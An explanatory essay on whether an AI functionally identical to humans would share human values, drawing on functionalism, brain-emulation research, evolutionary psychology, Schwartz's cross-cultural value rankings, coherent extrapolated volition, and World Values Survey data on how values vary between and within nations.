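# Would AI systems functionally identical to humans share human values?

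## What does it mean for an AI to be functionally identical to a human?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial systems pursue aims people would endorse. Much of the field expects an artificial mind to differ from a human one, so that its aims will need deliberate shaping. A less common view is that a machine built to work as a person works would also have human values. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, one of the researchers behind the main survey of brain emulation (the attempt to run a brain as a computer program) recalls starting out with that hope but is less certain of it now that AI is moving so fast. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay that opposes such work, grants that an emulated person would be an aligned or mostly aligned artificial general intelligence, "in a sense".

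The question is whether an AI that worked exactly as a human does would want what humans want, and both parts of it are ambiguous. Two brothers can have the same parents, much the same upbringing and the same attachment to money and family, and still go to court over their father's house. They share values in the sense that they care about the same things, but not in the sense that they want the same outcome. "Works exactly as a human does" is no more precise, since both brothers work as humans do and neither works exactly like the other.

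### Functionalism

The idea that a machine could want things in the way a person does rests on functionalism, a view in the philosophy of mind. It holds that whether a state is a pain, a belief or a desire depends on the role it plays, not on what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simplified example, in which pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and tends to cause anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, unless a stronger desire intervenes, wincing or moaning. In humans, some pattern of nerve activity plays that role. If something else played it in an android, the android would, on this view, be in pain too.

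The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the view its early computational form in the 1960s. He treated a mind as a Turing machine, an idealised digital computer whose workings a table of instructions specifies completely. Every line of the table has the same form:

*If the machine is in state S<sub>i</sub> and receives input I<sub>j</sub>, it goes into state S<sub>k</sub> and produces output O<sub>l</sub>.*

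Mental states are the S's in the machine table. They are more than habits of behaviour, because the effect of an input depends on the state the machine is already in. For example, someone who reads the forecast and believes it will rain will tend to take an umbrella if they also want to stay dry, but someone who enjoys singing in the rain can hold the same belief and leave the umbrella at home. The table contains nothing about neurons or silicon, so the same program can run on either. Putnam preferred a probabilistic version, in which the table gives only the probability of each next state. Later functionalists, following David Lewis, stopped treating each mental state as a state of the whole machine. They define beliefs, sensations and desires together, as the family of states that stand in the right causal relations to one another, to the senses and to behaviour.

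A want is then defined entirely by its place in that network. To want coffee is to be in a state that leads one to order coffee when someone offers it, unless one has a stronger desire to avoid it. Any system that reproduces the network therefore has the same wants. Two systems are functionally identical when the same inputs and inner states lead to the same further states and behaviour in both, whatever they are made of. This is the reason to think that functionally identical systems would share values.

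The philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China, linked by radio, jointly carrying out the functions of a single human brain. If functionalism is true, the country as a whole would have that brain's pains and desires, in addition to those of its citizens, which many readers find absurd. Putnam's version of functionalism rules this out by denying that a conscious system can have conscious parts. Brian Cutter discusses both the case and Putnam's restriction in *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, and is not convinced that the result is unacceptable.

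This objection matters less for a question about values than it first appears to. Block's case casts doubt on whether the country feels anything, but by construction the country would still turn down the bribe that the brain would turn down. A critic who thinks a machine has only make-believe wants must still expect it to act on them just as a person would, and those actions would affect other people. One can also expect the machine to have a mind without being a functionalist. David Chalmers holds that consciousness is something further than function, yet proposes a law of nature by which systems with the same causal organisation have the same experiences. Cutter argues that if humans have immaterial souls, one should give at least a middling credence to a functionally human-like AI having one too.

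### Three degrees of identity

Putnam's machine also shows an ambiguity in the phrase "functionally identical to a human", which could mean having the same program or having both the same program and the same memory. In a 1988 passage quoted in *On functionalism* (2023), Putnam recalls defining mental states by the states of a Turing machine together with the contents of its memory, the paper tape. Two machines with the same program but different tapes can behave quite differently. Functional identity means that if two systems' inner states match, what follows will match. It leaves open whether those states do match, and in two adults they never do.

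In the loosest sense, an AI is functionally identical to a human if it has the **same architecture**, meaning our learning machinery and innate drives. Innate drives are the inborn signals, such as hunger, pain and the pull of approval, from which a person's learned wants develop. This AI would start like a newborn, without anyone's life history or learned content, and might spend its childhood in a data centre with no parents or playmates.

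If the same system had a human upbringing, with a language, a body or a substitute for one, and people who praised and scolded it, it would differ from any given adult roughly as much as one adult differs from another. Evidence on how much people agree with each other is therefore directly relevant to how much such an AI would agree with them.

An **exact copy** is a duplicate of one particular adult's whole functional state, including memories and values. "Human" here means a specific individual, so the copy's values depend on who was copied, whether a kind woman or a tyrant. The match is complete only at the moment of copying, because the two have different experiences from then on. If Putnam was right to prefer the probabilistic machine, they could diverge even with identical experiences.

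The more an animal's behaviour comes from learning, the more a system that shares only its architecture can differ from a copy of it. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that flies have highly stereotyped brains in which the wiring drives function, whereas learning drives much of the function of the mammalian cortex. A fly's architecture therefore explains a good deal about any fly, but the human architecture explains far less about what a particular person wants.

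### Three senses of sharing values

Here, a preference is a disposition to favour one state of affairs over another. A value is more general and lasts longer. It is a standard, such as honesty, security or loyalty, by which someone judges many states of affairs. Preferences depend on beliefs and circumstances as well as values, so two people with the same values can prefer different things because one of them has misread the situation. More information can resolve that kind of disagreement, but not every kind.

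The weakest claim is that two minds have the same *kinds* of value. Both care about safety, standing, fairness, friends and comfort, for example, and neither cares about maximising the number of paperclips. A stronger claim is that they also *rank* those values alike, and so make the same trade-offs when two of them conflict. Nearly everyone cares about both liberty and security, but voters disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

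Agreeing on the ranking does not guarantee wanting the same outcomes, because many preferences are indexical, meaning that their object depends on who holds them. If two shipwrecked sailors each have the preference "that I be fed", equally strongly, they want different things to happen to the last biscuit. People can also want the same outcome while agreeing on little else, as when a merchant wants a bridge for trade and a builder wants it for the contract.

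The term "human values" also doesn't specify whose values are meant. An AI could share the values of the person it copies, of the town where it was raised, or of most people alive, and each claim would need separate evidence. Combining each degree of identity with each sense of sharing gives nine questions, and only some of those in the bottom row are answered by definition.

| | Same kinds of value | Same ranking | Same outcomes wanted |
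|---|---|---|---|
| **Same architecture** | Do innate drives produce the human kinds of value without people to grow up among? | Does anything inborn fix the order? | Would its drives make it seek things for itself, for people, or for neither? |
| **Same architecture and a human upbringing** | Do all human upbringings lead to the same kinds? | Would it differ from its neighbours as much as they differ from one another? | How many of its wants would concern itself and those close to it? |
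| **Exact copy of one adult** | Yes, with the original. How many others share them? | Yes, with the original, until experience changes one of them. With others, only as far as the original agreed with them. | Yes where the want does not mention its holder. Where it does, what becomes of "I"? |

### How near anyone has come to a copy

An emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. It is the only proposed route to an exact copy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a *simulation*, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an *emulation*, which matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions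 convincingly. But a diary contains far too little information to determine its writer's brain, so if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

Functional identity requires an emulation in this sense. According to the summary that Zanichelli and colleagues published online, even a minimal emulation must cover nearly all the neurons, rest on an accurate map of the synapses (the contacts between neurons), include a variety of cell types and run at the speed at which neurons fire. Meeting these requirements does not show that the emulation is accurate.

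Complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, exist for some small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, has had one since the 1980s. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced the largest so far by number of neurons in *A connectomics milestone*. It covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece of it imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues reported that people had fully checked 104 of the neurons in that piece at the time.

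Researchers trying to simulate a brain are held back less by computing power than by a lack of measurements to put into their models. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reports that a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to run a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. But nobody has yet recorded the individual activity of 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time; for the worm, the figure is about half. The shortage is worst for a copy of one living person, the case most relevant to values. According to a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, described in The Brighter Side of News's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, such a copy is limited by how completely and how often scientists can measure that person's brain. Electron microscopy,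 the source of nearly all the detailed brain maps, generally requires dead, fixed tissue.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed 91% "behavior accuracy" for a virtual insect steered through a simulated world by a model of the fly connectome. The underlying brain model comes from scientific research that Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues in Kristin Scott's group at Berkeley published in 2024. When the model's sugar-sensing neurons are switched on, activity spreads to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. The researchers tested the model's predictions on live flies, and some held while others failed. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a careful account in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, distinguishes the parts of the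 model that were measured from those that were not. The connectome supplies the layout of the wiring and the number of contacts, but another model predicted whether each synapse excites or inhibits, and the same thresholds and time constants were used across the entire brain.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a group led by Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington posted a control experiment that was awkward for Eon. They connected a worm's wiring to a fly's virtual body through a trainable network, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and reward, until the fly walked well. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* quotes Shiu conceding that the company's fly is not a full copy. Mineault says more bluntly that "we have not uploaded flies".

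If a worm's wiring can produce a fly's gait after enough training, then matching trained behaviour is weak evidence that two systems work the same way inside. A system's values in situations nobody has tested depend on those internal workings. Current models also mostly leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. Hunger, fear and reward work in large part through these chemicals, so the models are missing the part most closely tied to motivation.

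A similar doubt applies to the "digital twin" that a new Stanford project plans to build by training an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). The scans cannot resolve single neurons, so by the distinction above the model would be a simulation, however well it predicted brain activity. Both the Asimov Press essay and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimate that a human brain running on a computer is a few decades away.

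### Brain-like AI and language models

An AI could have the same architecture as a human without anyone scanning a brain. Engineers would need to work out how the brain learns, write software that learns the same way, and give it drives like ours. Some proposals focus on social drives. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that one motive for emulation research is the hope that AI with an architecture mirroring ours would be easier to align. No such system exists near human scale. Such a system would belong in the top row of the table, and raising it among people would move it to the middle row.

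Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, fit none of the rows. They learn from a huge amount of human writing, and companies then train them further to act as assistants, so their output can be hard to tell from a person's. But *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) calls modern AI architectures fundamentally different from brains, despite borrowed terms such as "neuron" and "network".

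Even so, language models are not wholly alien. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, argued in a December 2025 talk that training on so much human text makes human concepts of good and bad available to shape a model's preferences. Natural selection could not use the concept of genetic fitness to shape our ancestors' preferences, because they had no such concept. But Carlsmith also stressed that AI systems are built, and think, very differently from people. He compared them to image classifiers, which can be made to label a doctored picture of a gorilla a school bus, a mistake no human would make. Researchers therefore need to measure what each language model appears to value, because they cannot infer it from how human its prose sounds.

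## Why might minds built like ours be expected to share our values?

Such inferences are much safer between people. A traveller who reaches an unfamiliar village can assume that its inhabitants tell stories, make promises, keep secrets and get jealous. The anthropologist Donald E. Brown compiled a list of these human universals. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) points out that they are so common that anthropologists would hardly bother to report them from a newly discovered tribe. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers the evolutionary explanation that sexual reproduction forces the members of a species to share nearly all their complex machinery, including in the brain. If he is right, there is one human design, and an AI could in principle have it too.

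### One design per species

A complex adaptation, such as an eye or a system for producing fear, needs many genes working together. If one needs six genes, and each is present in a tenth of the population independently of the others, the chance that a given individual has all six is 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or one in a million. Almost everyone who carries one of the genes lacks at least one of the others and gets no benefit from it, so natural selection has almost nothing to act on.

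The same arithmetic works for any number of genes. If the complete adaptation needs *n* genes, each at frequency *p*, and gives its owner an advantage *s* in number of offspring, then the average advantage to someone who carries one of the genes is roughly

*s* × *p*<sup>*n* − 1</sup>

For six genes at 10%, that is a hundred-thousandth of *s*. At 90% it is 59% of *s*.

Complex adaptations have to build up gene by gene. Gene A spreads because it is useful by itself. Gene B, which works only alongside A, becomes useful once nearly everybody has A, and gene C needs both to be common first. Yudkowsky compares gene B to a fur coat, which is an advantage only where the weather is reliably cold, and the other genes in the population to that weather. By the time an adaptation involves dozens of genes, every member of the species has some version of it. The early genes also become hard to replace,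 since a new version of A that works better on its own may break B and C. For example, some of the genes that direct the growth of a human embryo have recognisable counterparts in fruit flies.

Sexual reproduction also prevents two rival designs from lasting side by side. Children get a random half of each parent's genes, so if two designs relied on different sets of genes, most children would inherit pieces of both but a working version of neither. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) make this argument at greater length in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. They compare an organism to a car engine, which will run with a radiator hose of a different colour or a slightly better or worse part. A part of radically different design will stop the engine unless the other parts change to match. In organisms, random mutation almost never supplies all the matching changes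 at once.

Yudkowsky allows an exception for the sexes. Neither sex can drive the other to extinction, so two designs persist. Selection can then give men and women different emotional make-ups where it pushes them in opposite directions. Men and women still share most of their genes. One of his readers remarked that a man carries the genes for building a uterus and can pass them on to his daughter.

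Other readers thought the argument too strong. One objected that gene B can spread when only 20% of the population has gene A, provided B does no harm without it. That is correct, since B's advantage then falls only to a fifth of *s*. But if B needs five other genes, each at that frequency, its advantage falls to less than a three-thousandth of *s*. So the argument allows for differences that rest on one or two genes, but makes it very unlikely that some people have an entire emotional system that others lack. Another objection is that some traits are most advantageous when they are rare. In a population of "doves", who back away from fights, a few "hawks" who escalate them will do well, and the two types can coexist indefinitely. Tooby and Cosmides accept that strategies like these may exist among people, but they expect that in most cases everyone has the machinery for both and circumstances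 determine which one a person uses.

Tooby and Cosmides argue that people share a basic design even though, identical twins aside, no two have the same genes. They attribute this genetic variety mainly to disease. Parasites adapt to the proteins of their hosts, so an individual with unusual proteins is harder to infect. Tooby and Cosmides compare people with different proteins to houses built of wood, brick and stone on the same floor plan. Termites from the wooden house could not infest the others, but a human tenant would find the rooms in the same places. Of human genetic variation, 85% lies within groups and only 7% between the populations people call races, so engineers copying the human design would get much the same result whichever nation they studied.

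### Common machinery, different settings

Everyone has a stomach, but stomachs differ in size, shape and acidity. Tooby and Cosmides expect minds to vary in the same way. They suppose that all humans have the same complex mechanism for regulating aggression, but that the level of provocation needed to trigger it varies, partly for genetic reasons. One of Yudkowsky's critics made a similar point about pity. Even if everyone has the capacity for pity, that doesn't determine how much a particular person will feel, and a psychopath may feel none.

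This is a large gap for values, because how someone ranks two values depends on how strongly each moves him. Two judges can both pity a thief and feel angry on behalf of his victim, yet pass different sentences because one feels the pity more strongly.

Experience adds further differences. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish a person's innate psychology, which they take to be universal, from the manifest psychology that develops from it in particular circumstances. The same innate procedures produce different adults in different surroundings, but they also limit which surroundings affect a person and what the effects can be. Diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen, but no diet will turn her into a dog. Similarly, the same dung repels people and attracts dung flies because the animals differ.

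The strongest part of the case for human-like AI is that a machine with human innate drives would at least respond to the things that shape children. A loving family would have little effect on a machine to which affection and disapproval meant nothing. But the machine's builders would still have to choose how strong each drive should be, and evolution has left that strength variable among humans. A machine with every human mechanism for pity, but with those mechanisms set so weak that it felt almost none, would still fall within the human range.

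### What people in different countries rank highest

If the evolutionary argument is right, people everywhere should recognise the same kinds of value. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has tested this more widely than almost anyone. He reasoned that every human group has to meet its members' biological needs, coordinate their actions and ensure its own survival. From these requirements he derived ten types of value, which he expected to find in all cultures.

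He arranges the ten values in a circle. The order is universalism (concern for everybody's welfare), benevolence, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, which borders on universalism. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. A manager can pursue both power and achievement by seeking a promotion, but may have to treat a colleague badly to get it, which conflicts with benevolence. One axis of the circle contrasts concern for others with self-advancement, and the other contrasts openness to change with conserving what exists. The theory predicts that people who rate one value highly will tend to rate its neighbours highly too, and the values opposite it lower.

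Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, asked whether people also rank the ten types in the same order. Respondents rated 56 or 57 single values, such as honesty or wealth, as guiding principles in their own lives, on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The main evidence came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, from Chile to Japan. To test the result more widely, they added about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 students from 54. The overall order hardly changed across the three sets of samples.

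| Value type | What it covers | Rank, national samples | Rank, teachers | Rank, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | honesty, loyalty, helping people close to oneself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | independent thought, creativity | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | equality, social justice, broad-mindedness | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | safety, stable relations | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | keeping to norms, restraining impulses | 5 | 5 | 6 |
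| Achievement | success by social standards | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | novelty, excitement | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | a group's customs and beliefs | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | wealth, dominance over others | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Individual nations' rankings were close to this order. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ratings of the ten types with the average for the other nations in the same set, where 1 would be a perfect match. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the national samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. The lowest among the 13 national samples was Chile's, at 0.80. The order does not seem to be an artifact of the questionnaire, since two half-length surveys, made by randomly splitting the items for each value type, gave similar results. The circular structure appeared clearly in all 13 national samples and in all but six of the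 other 110.

These figures compare averages, so they don't show how far individuals agree. A town where half the people love risk and half dread it can have the same average as one where everybody is lukewarm. Averages can also differ in important ways despite a high correlation. The two North American student samples had a mean correlation of 0.93 with the common pattern, yet American students ranked universalism seventh, far below its usual place, and achievement second. Schwartz and Bardi interpret this as much less concern for strangers and needy outsiders than is typical elsewhere.

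Schwartz and Bardi explain the order by what a group needs from its members. Most of all it needs them to cooperate with the people around them, since a family or village full of conflict may not survive. It also needs them to work and solve problems, and it has to let them satisfy some of their own desires, or they will stop contributing. Benevolence comes first because it directly supports cooperation. Self-direction motivates people to work and is satisfying in itself, usually without harming others. Power comes last because those who pursue it often harm or exploit others. Parents, teachers and leaders therefore praise the values that help the group and discourage those that harm it, and children absorb these priorities.

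The exceptions fit this account. In all the black African samples, the average respondent put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight, as did the students from Fiji and the Philippines. Schwartz and Bardi tentatively attribute this to the large households in the African countries, which averaged more than ten people. They suggest that in a crowded house with little privacy, obeying rules avoids the conflict that independence causes. Some of the data from these countries were unreliable.

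If they are right, the common ranking depends on both the brain and growing up among people who need one another's help and can reward or punish a child for its behaviour. An AI with every human drive but no family, and nothing to fear from its neighbours, would not face that pressure, and this evidence gives no reason to expect it to put benevolence first.

### Moral rules in 60 societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse studied moral rules using anthropologists' written records instead of questionnaires. Their theory is that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting what others already possess. They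 found 962 moral judgements of these behaviours in the records of 60 societies, and all but one were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly could win admiration as a show of dominance.

The study looked only for approval of cooperation, so it could not show how much of morality lies elsewhere, such as in rules about food or sex. It also could not show what people do when two of the cooperative rules conflict, as when a man can help his brother only by cheating a neighbour. And although all 60 societies may approve of helping one's group, people in each society mean a different group.

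### Would people agree if they thought for longer?

Supporters of the shared-values view can reply that much disagreement is superficial. People misjudge facts, contradict themselves and act in anger, and they might agree far more if they did not. The relevant values are then people's values on reflection, meaning those they would hold after learning more, thinking longer and resolving their inner conflicts.

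In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) made this idea the basis of a proposal for what a very powerful AI should do. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in an important sense Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if he felt less of it the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that, in the sense that matters, Fred does not want to kill Steve.

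Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everybody at once. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where the resulting wishes agree and leave the choice open where they don't. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. The AI would give less weight to wishes that were hard to predict, self-contradictory, or incomprehensible to the person's present self. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the idea, gives the example of an AI that stops people from being turned into paperclips but does not interfere with their pizza toppings.

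Psychological unity matters here because the AI would be extrapolating from human brains. Yudkowsky thinks human psychology contains hundreds of separate drives, too many to write down. An AI that followed only ten well-chosen principles would ignore the other drives, and might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their freedom. An AI with the full set of human drives would not need a list. That is a good argument for human-like AI, but Yudkowsky proposed consulting everyone rather than trusting the judgement of one such mind, because he thinks the programmers deserve no larger vote than anybody else.

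He also expected only partial agreement. He thought there was probably no single moral theory for everyone to discover, and Arbital likewise calls it unlikely that all humans are implicitly asking the same moral questions. One contributor to the online discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* feared that agreement becomes harder the further one extrapolates. Nobody has run the procedure, so we don't know whether it would converge. Yudkowsky called parts of his own essay obsolete before he had finished it, and Arbital recommends CEV only for a later AI, after a first one with a more limited task.

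Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to worry about their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing the same kind of AI, conclude that he should extrapolate from the values of all humanity, and then take that advice themselves. Both sides can agree to settle their dispute this way while their values remain as far apart as before. The terrorists agree partly because they expect everyone to come to accept Islam.

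### Defining human values by evolution

Roger Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025) offers an alternative that drops most of the extrapolation. It defines human values as the set of evolved adaptations that give people preferences about outcomes. Dearnaley wants to give this definition to AI systems that are already close to aligned and are trying to learn what people value, so that they have a scientific question to investigate instead of a philosophical one. He admits that the science is immature and that many of its current hypotheses are little more than plausible stories.

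On this definition, human values rank some pairs of outcomes but not others, which mathematicians call a partial ordering. Human extinction is worse than survival, for example, but our evolved psychology does not determine how much individual freedom a society should give up for cohesion. Many complete rankings are compatible with such an ordering, and where people disagree, the definition leaves the matter open. Dearnaley also allows for conditional values. If people who grew up in danger consistently cared more about cohesion, that tendency could itself be an adaptation, and so a human value. He returns to something like CEV when evolved tastes harm people, as the love of sugar and fat now does.

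A commenter objected that evolved human values include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe, so an AI that copied them would not be safe. Dearnaley agrees about the danger. He expects any evolved being, including a human upload, to have a survival instinct and interests of its own. He says humans could ally with uploads, but could not make uploads care only about humans without "brainwashing them into slavery". He therefore wants AI systems that thoroughly understand human values but lack human self-interest. By his definition, a functionally human AI would not be aligned, because it would have human values.

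This evidence supports a fairly confident yes to one question in the opening table, since human upbringings do seem to lead to the same kinds of value almost everywhere. Nearly everyone would therefore share the kinds of value held by an exact copy of one adult. An AI with the same architecture but no upbringing would have the machinery from which those values develop, but all the survey respondents had grown up among other people, so whether the values would develop without other people is unknown. The evidence also supports a common ranking of values in national averages among people raised in society, but gives no reason to think that anything inborn fixes that ranking. The table's question about wanting the same outcomes is still unanswered. Dearnaley's list of what evolution has led each of us to want includes all the money in every bank vault in town, so people can share a kind of value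 and still want conflicting outcomes.

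## How much do values differ between nations, and between people within a nation?

The common ranking of values is based on averages, and Schwartz and Bardi point out that individuals have quite different priorities, both within a society and across societies. If most of this disagreement is between nations, the country where a machine with a human upbringing grows up matters a great deal, but if most of it is between people in the same nation, no choice of country will produce agreement.

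Researchers have given almost opposite answers, partly because some compare countries and others compare people.

### Countries on a map

The best-known source of national comparisons is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and whose eighth round runs from 2024 to 2026. Its interviewers question a representative sample of adults in each country. Respondents rate how far divorce, abortion or cheating on taxes can be justified, from "never" to "always". They also say how much confidence they have in the churches, and choose from a list up to five qualities they think children should learn. Every round has new respondents, so the survey can track changes in a country's values but not in an individual's.

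The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed answers like these into two dimensions and plotted each country as a single point. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and having a say in public life. Two dimensions are enough to account for about 81% of the differences between national averages on the forty values questions asked in every round.

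Australia and Pakistan are far apart on this kind of map, but their answers to one question were initially close. The second row of the table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable).

| | Australia, first survey | Australia, latest | Pakistan, first survey | Pakistan, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose obedience as an important quality in children | 39% | 18% | 32% | 49% |
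| How far divorce is justifiable | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Australians were at first slightly more likely than Pakistanis to choose obedience, but the two countries then moved in opposite directions. They already disagreed about divorce, and that gap grew from 0.35 to 0.59 because Australians changed their views while Pakistanis mostly did not.

National averages have also drawn apart on a larger scale, across the 76 countries that took part at least twice between 1981 and 2022, with about 406,000 respondents. The standard deviation of the national averages, which is roughly a country's typical distance from the middle, grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It rose by 141% for the acceptability of homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. Average answers on such questions became steadily more permissive in Europe, the Americas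 and Oceania, but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, became more alike.

The values of two nations can diverge even as their people grow richer and watch the same films. Hong Kong and Canada both had an income of roughly $25,000 per head in 2000 and twice that by the early 2020s. Over that period the average acceptability of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap widened by half.

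This divergence between countries could be a false trend caused by changes in which countries took part in each round, although it also appears among countries that took part repeatedly. Among 33 countries with data from each of three decades, values diverged between the 1990s and the 2000s but showed no clear further change in the 2010s. Disagreement within countries has risen in some and fallen in others, with no general trend.

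Countries with the most unusual average values also tend to have the most agreement among their citizens. Swedes and Norwegians mostly accept divorce and abortion, while people in China and in Ghana largely agree among themselves on different values. People in India and South Africa disagree more with their compatriots, and their national averages are closer to the world's. A country with an average close to the world's may therefore contain few people who resemble that average.

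How far values seem to differ also depends on the questions asked. According to the European Social Survey (2023), which uses Schwartz's ten values, researchers usually measure values piecemeal, through attitudes in particular areas such as religion, morality, politics or work, partly because they lack a theory of the basic motives behind those attitudes. An answer about divorce also depends on beliefs, such as whether children suffer more from a bad marriage than from its end, so a wide gap on divorce need not mean an equally wide gap in the underlying values. But a machine would have to act on particular questions like this one, on which people would still disagree.

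### The between-country share

To see how much the values of people in two countries overlap, one has to divide the total variation in a value into variation between countries and variation within them. A map of national averages leaves out the variation within countries.

The usual measure of variation is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Let *B* be the variance of the country averages and *W* the average variance among people in the same country. Then

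between-country share = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

Statisticians call this the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if every country has the same average and 1 if countries differ but everyone within each country agrees.

The share also determines how much further apart two foreigners typically are than two compatriots. If two people are picked at random from the same country, the average of their squared difference is 2*W*. If they come from different countries picked at random, the difference between the two averages adds 2*B*. Taking square roots gives the typical gap in each case, known as the root-mean-square gap, and the ratio between them is

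√((*W* + *B*) / *W*) = 1 / √(1 − share)

Suppose people rate the importance of security on a six-point scale, the total variance of their answers is 1, and 10% of that variance is between countries. Then *B* is 0.1 and *W* is 0.9. The typical gap between two people from the same country is √1.8, or 1.34 points. The typical gap between two people from different countries is √2, or 1.41 points, which is only about 5% larger.

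A share of 10% still allows large differences between some countries. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the standard deviation of the country averages in this example is 0.32 points, a third of the standard deviation among people in the same country. Two countries at opposite ends of the range, each two standard deviations from the middle, would have averages 1.26 points apart. Even then, if the answers followed a bell curve and people from the two countries were paired at random, the person from the low-scoring country would care more about security in about one pair out of six.

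The same calculation works with real figures from the Australian and Pakistani answers about obedience. In the latest results, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis included it. Despite this gap, the between-country share is about 11% for these two countries alone, counted equally. A randomly chosen Australian and Pakistani have a 49% chance of giving different answers. The chance is 30% for two Australians, because most of them leave obedience out, and 50% for two Pakistanis, so a Pakistani is about as likely to disagree with another Pakistani about obedience as with an Australian.

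Nations differ more on divorce. Australia and Pakistan average 0.74 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers on this scale with an average of *m* cannot have a variance above *m*(1 − *m*), so the averages limit how much people within each country can differ. At least 35% of the variation therefore lies between the two countries, and the typical gap between an Australian and a Pakistani is at least 44% larger than between two people from the same country. This is a strong national difference, but the two countries were selected for their contrast, and divorce is one of the questions on which nations differ most. The share of variation between nations is much smaller across many countries and the broader kinds of value.

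### What surveys of individuals have found

Inglehart and Welzel defended the use of country averages by writing that "cross-national differences dwarf the differences within given societies" (quoted in Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, 2013, *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*). This implies that a very large share of the variance in values is between countries. If "dwarf" meant that country averages were spread twice as widely as the people within a country, the share would be 80%.

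Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, tested whether people's values divide along national lines, using three datasets, each with a different measure of values.

| Questionnaire | Respondents | Countries | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | representative samples | 19, all European | 42,359 |
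| World Values Survey | representative samples | 62 | 84,887 |

Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People almost everywhere agreed that values connected with making their own choices, having close ties with others and being competent were very important. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that the results refute strong claims that culture determines values. The third data set is especially hard to reconcile with such claims because it comes from the same survey as the map.

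If a culture is a system of meanings that its members share, people within a nation should agree on cultural values, and nations should differ on them. Fischer and Schwartz found that only the conformity values came close to this pattern. The African samples in Schwartz and Bardi's study also ranked conformity unusually high, and the importance of obedience in children is among the answers on which nations have moved furthest apart since 1981. These results from different questionnaires suggest that where nations do differ in values, much of the difference concerns how far a person should submit to the expectations of others.

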